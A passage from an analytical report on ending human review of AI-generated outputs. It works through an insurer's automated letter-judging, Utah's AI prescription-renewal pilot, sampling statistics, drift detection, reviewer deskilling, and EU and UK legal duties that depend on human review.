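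The state also reported a higher figure of 97%. Whenever the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and the 97% counts every recommendation that at least one of them accepted. Some of the increase is legitimate, because physicians differ and the first one may have been too cautious. But nobody checked whether a second physician would have objected to any of the renewals that the first one accepted.

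A rough correction is possible if the two physicians are interchangeable. The second physician accepted some recommendations that the first had questioned, about 6% of the total. A second physician reading everything should therefore also have questioned about 6% that the first accepted, leaving 85% accepted by both. The acceptance rate is then 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether it counts recommendations accepted by both physicians, by a single physician reviewing alone, or by at least one of the two. All three rates are below 98%, and the fairest one to compare with Legion's targets, 91%, is well below it.

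The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. That doesn't mean they were lenient, and the state has started an independent review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes them reviewing the software's recommendation using information the software had gathered. Automation bias could have raised their agreement. If the chatbot never asked about a new symptom, a physician reading its notes would have had no reason to object.

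In an independent test, a second group of physicians who don't work for Doctronic would read the patient's records and have a chance to question the patient, without seeing the software's recommendation. This would cost far more than the present review, but a few hundred cases would be enough to show whether 91% is roughly right.

The live results were also much lower than an earlier figure. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the Department of Commerce had cited a match with physicians in more than 99% of cases. Doctronic's proposal to the state gives a similar figure, 99.2%, from a company study of 500 urgent-care appointments. That study compared treatment plans for people with new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a long-term prescription is still suitable. An insurer that tested its judge model on motor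 claims could see a similar drop in agreement when it used the model on claims for burst pipes.

### Objections and expansion

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, complained that it learned of the pilot only after launch. It also argued that renewing a prescription is medical rather than clerical work, because each renewal is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, the board warned, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for years. According to minutes published by the State of Utah, the chair, Alan Smith, has also pointed out that the software's interpretation can be no better than the history it receives.

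The state refused a day later. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks.

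That answer deals with phase one, but the board's objection applies mostly to the later phases. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took the objection more seriously in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued two weeks later. The office accepts that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose can depend on recent kidney tests or blood pressure readings that a pharmacy database doesn't contain. It also argues that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent results.

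Both points seem right. If the usual check is a quick click, software that asks eight kinds of question could be an improvement, but agreement with a physician working through a queue would be a weak test of that software. The office decided not to require access to full records. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend either that access or a free video appointment, and record why a patient declined.

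In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions for acne. It chooses only from treatments that clinicians have approved in advance, and it excludes severe cases and oral drugs. August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes, but neither pilot had begun when the article was written. In the same month the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

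Doctronic has moved more slowly than it hoped. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. About seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the office grants an extension.

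### What 250 cases can prove

To pass the first stage, Legion's software must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, so it can disagree on at most four. Four disagreements in 250 is 1.6%, but the long-run rate could be higher. Software with a long-run disagreement rate of 3.6% would still have about a 5% chance of four or fewer disagreements in 250 requests, so a pass with four rules out, with 95% confidence, only long-run rates above about 3.6%. In the next stage, nine disagreements in 1,000 requests would rule out rates above about 1.6%.

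Software with a long-run disagreement rate of 2% would pass the 250-request stage 44% of the time, and software with a 3% rate would pass 13% of the time. But software with a 2% rate would pass the 1,000-request stage less than 1% of the time. So most of the statistical evidence comes from the phase when prescriptions go out before anyone reads them. At a 2% rate, about 20 of the 1,000 patients in that phase would receive a renewal that a physician would have questioned.

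Even good software, with a true error rate of 1%, would have an 11% chance of missing the 98% target. A company that wants to try again should have to start a new set of 250 requests. If it could keep adding requests until the running percentage passed 98%, almost any software close to the target would pass eventually.

For serious harm, the hoped-for number of cases is zero, and a simple rule gives the uncertainty. Suppose that each case goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

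(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in 250 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and if there are none in 1,250, it could be as high as about 0.24%. Nolla's first stage covers only 100 patients, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of 3%. To show that fewer than one case in 10,000 causes serious harm, an organisation would need about 30,000 cases with no serious harm.

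The rule also assumes that somebody would notice a failure. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a patient whose kidneys slowly worsen on an unsuitable dose may not connect the two for a year, and might then tell a family doctor rather than the state.

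Agreement rates don't measure harm directly either. Many disagreements are harmless. Doctronic rated its own disagreements on a published scale, and the cases it reported ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. But Legion's software could pass with one disagreement in 250, an agreement rate of 99.6%, even if that disagreement involved a dangerous drug interaction.

Harm can also occur when the software and the physician agree. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies, physicians caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. If Legion's reviewers did no better, four objections in 250 would mean about 12 unsuitable renewals, or nearly 5%. The insurer should therefore set separate limits for overall agreement and for severe errors, and plant known faults in the first stage to measure how many its reviewers notice.

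### Auditing what goes out

Once staff stop reading every letter, the audit sample becomes the insurer's main evidence about what customers receive. Suppose the insurer releases the 9,200 letters that its judge model passes each week, and careful readers check 200 of them at ten minutes each, which takes about 33 hours. On average, fewer than two of the 200 will be faulty. In about one week in six, the sample will contain no faulty letters, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement.

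A rarer fault can stay hidden for months. Suppose that one released letter per thousand cites a clause that the insurer has withdrawn. The chance that all 200 letters in a week's sample are free of this fault is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, so the fault has only an 18% chance of appearing. The chance that it has appeared in at least one sample reaches 95% after 15 weeks, but by then about 138 customers will have received such a letter. If the readers notice the fault in only 65% of the letters that have it, the chance of catching it in a given week falls to 12%.

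The number of letters sampled matters much more than the percentage. A sample of 200 would be almost as informative if the insurer released 100,000 letters a week. Doctronic's 5–10% a month could therefore be more than enough or nearly useless. With 10,000 renewals a month, physicians would read at least 500, but with 200 they might read ten, and a problem affecting one patient in 20 would have a 60% chance of not appearing in those ten. For small programmes, a minimum number of reviews would be a better rule than a percentage.

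The insurer can make better use of its 33 hours by reading more of the letters in which a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose 10% of released letters are claim refusals. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 refusals, and a fault affecting 1% of refusals would have an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. If readers took 100 refusals and 100 other letters instead, the chance would rise to 63%.

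The insurer then has to weight the results by each group's share of all letters when it estimates the overall fault rate. If readers found four faulty letters among the 100 refusals and one among the 100 others, pooling the two samples would give 2.5%. The correct estimate is 10% of 4% plus 90% of 1%, or 1.3%. This estimate is usually less precise than one from a purely random sample of the same size, but the insurer learns more about refusals.

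Utah's memo applies the same idea to drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposes that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal and escalate the case if the patient reports any. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and has since done so. The insurer, too, may never want to move its riskiest outputs beyond the first stage.

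Auditors should occasionally read stopped letters as well. In the Doctronic results, nearly a third of escalations seemed unnecessary, and an audit of renewals alone would never have revealed them. Auditors should also sample letters that staff have rewritten, because people make mistakes too.

It also matters who does the audit. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, provides for state-vetted outside auditors and lets the company give them de-identified patient data. The insurer could use claims handlers from a different department. Software should select the letters at random, and the team that runs the judge model shouldn't pick them or overrule the readers' verdicts.

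### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the drafting model or the judge that makes earlier measurements unreliable. These three causes can have the same visible effect. If the insurer's judge used to stop 8% of letters and now stops 12%, the drafting model may be making more mistakes, a storm may have brought more complicated claims, or the judge's supplier may have updated it.

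The insurer can check the judge by having it rate the same old letters every week. It could use 100 faulty letters and 100 sound ones from the calibration set, together with the documents the judge originally received. The letters never change, so a lasting change in the verdicts must come from the judge or its instructions. If the verdicts stay the same while the share of stopped letters rises, the cause is the new drafts or the claims.

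Rating the same letters twice can also reveal smaller changes than drawing a new sample can. Suppose the judge originally caught 80 of the 100 faulty letters and now catches 70. With two separate samples, a difference of that size could easily be luck. With the same letters, the insurer can compare the two verdicts on each one. If the judge now misses 12 that it used to catch and catches two that it used to miss, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 14 verdicts changed at random, 12 or more would change from caught to missed less than 1% of the time. The insurer should first run the set twice on the same day to learn how many verdicts change when nothing else has.

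Old letters can't show how the judge handles a type of claim that didn't exist when the insurer collected them, so the insurer still needs the random audit. Their labels can also go out of date. If the insurer shortens its appeal period from 60 days to 45, a letter that gives 60 days becomes faulty unless the judge receives the old policy with it.

Auditors' judgments can also drift. An auditor may read less carefully after three months of finding almost nothing, or become stricter after a complaint. The insurer can check for this by mixing a few old letters, unmarked, into each auditor's weekly share and seeing whether the auditors still reach the same verdicts.

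Some changes are deliberate. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, since physicians found many escalations overcautious. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait. But it would probably also approve some requests that the software now rightly escalates, and the 91% agreement rate describes the system before the change. Michelle Mello of the Stanford Health Policy Institute, quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may significantly change an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

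It would be sensible to put any new model, rubric or pass mark through a shorter version of the earlier stages. The insurer could run the new judge alongside the old one for a week and have staff read the letters on which the two judges disagree. This takes much less time than a full review, but it can't reveal faults that both judges miss.

### When to bring review back

Managers should decide in advance what would make them restore staff review. Once the savings are in the budget, they can easily find reasons to wait for more data. Utah's rules are clearer about moving forward than about moving back. A missed benchmark stops the advance, and the office can end an agreement at any time. But ending a pilot is too drastic a response to a moderate problem, so the insurer needs some smaller steps.

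One trigger could be the number of faulty letters in the weekly audit. If 80 of the 9,200 released letters were faulty, a sample of 200 would contain five or more faulty letters only about 3% of the time, or roughly once every 30 weeks. If the fault rate tripled, this would happen in about 60% of weeks, so the insurer would probably notice within two weeks. If the rate only doubled, it would happen in 27% of weeks. A running total over four weeks would detect smaller changes better, but more slowly, and the insurer could use both.

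One severe error should be enough to trigger a response. If an auditor finds a letter that wrongly tells a customer that the time to appeal has passed, the insurer shouldn't wait for four more. It could hold all letters of that type, search the past month's letters for the same mistake and resume only after finding the cause. Other triggers don't need an auditor, such as a sudden change in the share of letters that the judge stops, documents missing from its requests, or several similar complaints from customers.

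The insurer could restore review for only some letters. Reviewing about 1,000 refusal letters would take around 33 hours a week, compared with 333 for all 10,000 letters. The insurer still has to know who would read them. If the nine reviewers have moved to other jobs, it can't rely on a trigger that calls them back at a day's notice.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes, following a series of outages in its retail business. Amazon disputed the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

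The disagreement about the cause matters because extra approval for AI-assisted changes would do little to prevent outages with other causes. An organisation can settle the disagreement only if it has recorded which changes an AI tool wrote or suggested, and who approved them. Even when AI-assisted changes are the cause, senior approval won't catch every defect. In the coding experiment, even the advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the hidden defects, and a senior engineer with a long queue of other people's changes may well do worse.

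## What else is lost when staff stop reading the outputs

Reviewers do more than stop faulty letters. Someone who reads hundreds of letters a week may notice a kind of mistake the rubric doesn't mention. The insurer can also use reviewers' verdicts to check its judge model. Reading the letters keeps reviewers familiar with the policies, and no letter goes out until a reviewer approves it. The insurer can lose all of this even if its judge model catches more errors than the reviewers did.

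### Mistakes that nobody has thought of

Suppose the insurer closes a telephone helpline, but the drafting model keeps putting the old number in letters. The rubric covers payments, deadlines, clauses and completeness, so it gives the judge model no grounds to reject these letters. A reviewer who knows the line has closed may notice the number without being told to check it.

It is hard to write down every requirement before reading any outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who built language-model products for a living as they set up automated checks on a model's outputs. The model's task was to pick out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets. Participants graded some of the outputs as good or bad, and the software used their grades to choose among possible checks.

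Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. Another hadn't considered whether the model should be allowed to list Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike.

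Shankar and colleagues doubted that criteria would settle with more time, because criteria depend on the model's outputs, and a new model makes new mistakes. Their study could not test this, because participants had at most 40 minutes and never used their checks on a live product. Changes to criteria also aren't always improvements. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over two rounds grew more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they sometimes valued length over factual accuracy.

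Software can now find some criteria missing from a rubric by comparing several attempts at the same task. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One AI agent enters formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both full marks, although only the formulas will update when the data change. Comparing the two spreadsheets shows that the rubric should also check for formulas.

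In the main test, the finished rubrics passed 29.5% of 312 wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original file. Comparing attempts probably contributed little to this gain, because the software used only one attempt per task and also had information from a reference solution. When it used attempts by three different models, it revised 29 of 259 rubrics, including 20 that had seemed acceptable after one attempt. AI agents audited 19 of those 20 revisions and judged 11 to be improvements and four to be harmful. A revision could do harm, for example, by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Similarly, comparing the insurer's letters won't reveal the old telephone number if it appears in all of them.

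Asking a model to write the rubric doesn't solve this. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), model-written rubrics tend to focus on surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements such as safety limits.

A judge model with a very broad rubric might catch unexpected faults, but it may also raise too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, used 21 automated evaluators that each look for one kind of fault and introduced five broader ones to catch faults nobody had anticipated. On 2,482 test cases, the broad evaluators flagged between 2% and 21% of outputs, while the median for the specific ones was 0.04%. The team couldn't make the broad evaluators precise enough to use, so it concluded that it should decide which instructions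 matter most and build a specific evaluator for each. That again leaves people to find the unexpected faults.

Adding a line to the rubric for a newly found fault may not be enough to make the automated judge catch it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria for rating 1,000 health conversations. Following the reversed criteria would have reversed every verdict, but the judge reversed only 17% of its verdicts on one model's answers and 32% on another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been flawed. Still, the insurer should test each new line on letters that break it.

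Reviewers need much less vigilance to discover a new kind of fault than to stop every letter that contains it. If 50 letters a week give the old telephone number and reviewers notice it 10% of the time, about 45 of those letters go out. But there is a 99.5% chance that at least one reviewer notices the number that week, and a single report is enough to fix the rest. If only five letters a week contain it, the chance falls to 41%.

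Random audits can preserve part of this. A weekly sample of 200 released letters would include at least one of the 50 about two weeks in three, but at least one of the five only about one week in ten. Auditors also need somewhere to report problems that aren't in the rubric. If their form covers only payments, deadlines and clauses, they may notice the telephone number but have nowhere to record it.

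### Labels for rechecking the judge

While staff read every letter, careful readers can recheck the ones on which staff and the judge model disagree. Once routine review ends, staff read only the letters the judge stops, so they don't see the faulty letters it lets through.

The insurer needs examples of faulty letters that the judge missed to see whether the judge keeps misreading the same clause. If staff read every letter while the judge rated them in the background, staff would find between 24 and 52 such letters a week, depending on how often staff and the judge miss the same faults. A weekly audit of 200 released letters finds fewer than two, so it would take between 14 and 30 weeks of audits to collect as many examples as one week of full review.

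Fresh labels also help show whether a sudden change in the ratings reflects a change in the outputs. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a day. A supplier's upgrade to the judge model caused the drop, but staff had to investigate before they could rule out a problem with the outputs. A few hundred recently labelled outputs would probably have let them do so faster.

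The company later had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures its evaluators had reported over six months, and it confirmed 6% of them. After changes to the rubrics, the judge models and the number of repeated runs, the share of flags on the test cases that marked real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%. The evaluators also caught all 570 severe failures the team had made up as a test. But Rohlfs and colleagues didn't measure how many real failures the evaluators miss, which would require people to label outputs that had passed.

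Adding more models can't fully replace staff who read the outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when one model rates another and a third checks the rating, the results can come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. For example, a shared preference for fluent writing could get stronger at each step.

Human raters may also be helping to train the system that replaces them. In September 2025 Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers from Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Most worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Wired cited internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could do the raters' work (Goreja, 2025, *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*). *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* (Outlook Business) reports an allegation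 that the company was using the raters to train it.

Google's spokesperson, Courtenay Mencini, replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers. The reply didn't address the automated rater. It is also unclear whether the rater contributed to the job losses. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* notes that it may not have been ready to take over the work, and many of the workers thought they lost their jobs because they had complained about pay.

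Even an automated judge trained on thousands of expert ratings needs new ones when the product or the rules change. An organisation that has let its experienced raters go will have to find and train others before it can produce those ratings.

### Whether people lose the skill

Reviewers who stop reading outputs may get worse at reviewing them, which matters if the insurer expects them to handle difficult letters or to take over when the judge fails. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from other kinds of work.

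The most discussed study involved 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

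This looks like a loss of skill, but the study wasn't randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections, including that the patients differed between the two periods and that the number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI detection. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared after adjustment for patient differences and other factors. The trial was small enough to have missed a moderate decline, and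 its data are compatible with a fall to about 23% for the experienced doctors.

In both studies, the doctors kept examining patients. The insurer's reviewers would stop reading most letters, so they could lose more skill. But comparing a date in a letter with a date in a policy takes less practice than spotting a polyp on a moving image.

Two experiments come closer to reading text. The first is one of the randomised online trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). Some participants had an AI assistant for five reading-comprehension questions and then lost it without warning. They answered 76% of the next three questions correctly, compared with 89% for people who had never had the assistant. They also skipped 8% of these questions, compared with 1%, so giving up may explain up to about half of the gap. The session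 took about 13 minutes and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the result probably reflects reduced effort more than lost ability.

In the other experiment, 67 participants spent four weeks judging whether news headlines with images were real, sometimes with help from a chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot. By the fourth week, participants were 15.3 points worse at judging new items immediately after using it, mostly because they missed fake ones. But their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session didn't change significantly. This suggests a temporary drop in vigilance rather than a lasting loss of skill. Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their performance, since about a quarter felt they were improving, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on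 AI for accurate news*.

Staff who never learn the task may be a bigger problem than staff who forget it. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers completed a programming task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Similarly, a claims handler who joins the insurer after staff stop reviewing letters might know the rubric but never have seen the mistakes a plausible letter can contain.

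None of these studies followed reviewers who had stopped reading, so the size of the effect on the insurer's staff is a guess. After six months, they could probably still compare two dates. Their knowledge of recent policy changes and of the mistakes the drafting model tends to make would fade sooner. The insurer could limit this loss by sharing its weekly audit among the nine reviewers instead of giving it to one specialist. Each would read about 22 letters, which takes less than four hours.

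### Who can stop a release

Under staff review, a letter isn't sent until someone approves it, so a reviewer who is unsure can leave it in the queue. Once software releases every letter that passes the automated rating, a letter goes out unless someone stops it, and that person needs both the authority and a reason to do so.

A bad rating may change little, as The Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts show. The newspaper launched the podcasts, which it tailors to each listener, in its app in December 2025. Staff had first marked test scripts as publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% failed in three rounds of tests, according to *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025). An internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product review team still recommended going ahead, with a label saying that the tool could make errors, while it worked with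 the newsroom on the remaining problems.

After the Washington Post launched its AI podcasts, staff described faults ranging from mispronounced words to invented quotations. The head of standards called the mistakes frustrating, and one editor wrote that the newspaper should withdraw the tool immediately. A spokesperson responded that the podcasts were labelled as a beta, that beta testing is a normal part of developing digital products, and that products launch fully only if they succeed with customers. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the newspaper said it would continue the podcasts.

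The failure rates may overstate how bad the scripts were. Testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, to collect as many problems as possible. The published figures also don't separate invented quotations from clumsy wording. Even so, the testers had found most of the scripts unfit to publish, and the podcast launched anyway. A beta label warns listeners but doesn't help people the podcast misquotes.

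People gave these ratings, but a judge model's ratings would have been just as easy to set aside. Ratings protect customers only if someone has to act on them. If the insurer holds letters when the share stopped by the judge model suddenly rises, it should name one manager who can lift the hold and who must record the reason for lifting it. That manager's bonus should not depend on clearing the queue.

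Managers who are willing to act may still not know what to change. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. Some had collected a lot of data on failures but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the documents supplied to the model or the model itself was at fault. A reviewer with the claim file open can often explain what went wrong with a letter, but a falling pass rate shows only that there is a problem.

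### When the review was only nominal

Many reviewers may never have done any of these things. In the experiment with replies to patients, at least 35% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. A reviewer who approves a letter after ten seconds probably won't discover a new fault, gets little practice, and stops almost no faulty letters. Their verdict is also nearly useless as a label.

Such a check can be worse than none if people rely on it. The insurer's managers might decide against fixed checks or an audit because they believe someone has already read every letter carefully. Ending the review would remove that false assurance and free 333 hours a week. Legal duties aside, this is a strong argument for ending it, but only if the insurer tells everyone who relied on the review and spends some of the time on checks that work.

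A review with a low catch rate can still be more than a formality. Reviewers who notice the old telephone number only one time in ten will miss most of those letters, but they are very likely to discover the problem. van der Maden and colleagues defend informal reading, which practitioners call "vibe checks", as a necessary response to unpredictable outputs. Their interviews show that practitioners depend on it, but not how many faults it finds.

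The insurer can look for evidence of each function separately.

| Function | Signs that reviewers perform it | Signs that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new kinds of fault | Their reports led to new rubric lines or fixed checks | Customers reported new faults first |
| Producing labels | Careful readers confirm most of their verdicts | Careful readers find many faults in approved letters |
| Keeping up their skill | They catch more planted faults than new staff do | They do no better than new staff |
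| Stopping releases | They have halted letters until someone fixed the cause | Managers routinely overrule them |

Past records are easy to examine but can be ambiguous. A year with no halted releases could mean that reviewers lacked the authority to halt one or that nothing serious happened. Planting a fault that the rubric doesn't cover is a better test. The insurer could put a disconnected telephone number in 20 letters and see whether anyone reports it. If nobody does, reviewers probably notice this kind of fault less than about 14% of the time. If someone does, the insurer can see how long the report takes to reach a person who can hold the other letters.

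Finding out whether reviewers lose skill when they stop reading requires a comparison over time. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a protocol for measuring how well people check things after AI assistance. It cites studies with conflicting results, so the insurer has good reason to test its own staff. The insurer could choose four of its nine reviewers at random to stop reading for three months while the other five continue. Each reviewer would then check letters containing 20 planted faults, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

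With so few people, the test couldn't reliably distinguish a decline of less than about 14 percentage points from chance. But if both groups caught only a quarter of the faults, the insurer would know that daily reading hadn't been preserving much skill.

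## Legal duties that depend on human review

An organisation may have to keep some staff review even if its judge model catches more errors than its staff do. Several laws treat an output differently depending on whether a person examined it before release, and none of the laws described below sets a minimum share of errors that review must catch.

### Text published to inform the public

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. Apart from some law-enforcement uses, they can omit the disclosure only if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher or, for small companies, whichever is lower.

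The rule doesn't cover the insurer's letters because private correspondence doesn't count as published. It probably would cover a model-written page on the insurer's website about keeping a home safe in a flood.

A judge model's approval can't replace the human review. In guidelines issued in July 2026, the European Commission (2026) describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject, who must at least check the facts. The guidelines exclude "automated review processes". In one of their examples, a second AI system reviews and edits a set of articles before a human editor checks the grammar, and the articles still need a label. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Act itself uses the term "human review", so a court is unlikely to accept a judge model instead.

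The exemption no longer applies if software makes substantive changes to a text after an editor has approved it. A publisher whose model shortens approved articles would therefore need someone to check the shortened versions. Reading a random sample after publication wouldn't be enough, because the exemption covers only texts that somebody reviewed.

The European Commission confirms in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* that it considers the voluntary code of practice adequate for showing compliance with the rule. Media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy for review before publication, enough staff to carry it out, and a named person or company with editorial responsibility. They don't have to document each review, which saves paperwork but makes it hard for an authority to find out whether anyone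 checked a particular article.

Publishers can still release text based only on a judge model's rating, as long as they label it. For a website with thousands of automatically written pages, labeling them would cost far less than paying a competent person to read them.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that employers use to select job applicants and banks use to assess borrowers. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone isn't enough.

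Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to the risk and the setting, but it doesn't generally require a person to read every output. An organisation could therefore let software handle routine cases and escalate doubtful ones. A judge model could help sort the cases, but the overseer must be a person. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

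These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council had given final approval to an amendment of the Act that delays them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The listed uses include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims for burst pipes, so the insurer's letter-writing model is probably not high-risk.

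### Decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matters more to the insurer. Article 22, which the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* quotes, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards still apply in these cases, and when the decision relies on a contract or consent, they include the right to have a human intervene.

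Suppose the insurer's model reads a burst-pipe claim, concludes that the damage came from a gradual leak and writes a refusal, which the insurer sends after the judge model approves it. No person took part, so Article 22 probably applies. If a claims handler had refused the claim and the model had only written the letter, a person would have made the decision, even if nobody read the letter. The insurer could stop reviewing the letters without making automated decisions, provided handlers still decide the claims.

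Human involvement at the end may not be enough if software has effectively settled the matter earlier. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders who used its scores made decisions. According to the National Law Review, the EU's highest court disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court left a German court to determine whether national law contained a valid exception. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the EU court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

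For example, a bank's model might read a customer's account history and write a recommendation to refuse a loan. If the loan officer almost always follows the model's recommendations, the recommendation itself could count as the decision. SCHUFA and the lenders were separate companies, so it is less certain that a court would apply the same reasoning within one bank.

A fine against Uber shows how expensive a breach can be. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions*. Uber has appealed and says its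 policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case didn't involve a language model, but a company that automates refusals could face the same dispute over whether anyone really reviewed them.

The EU may still amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes this as a step towards negotiations. Article 22 applies as it stands until those negotiations finish.

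### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

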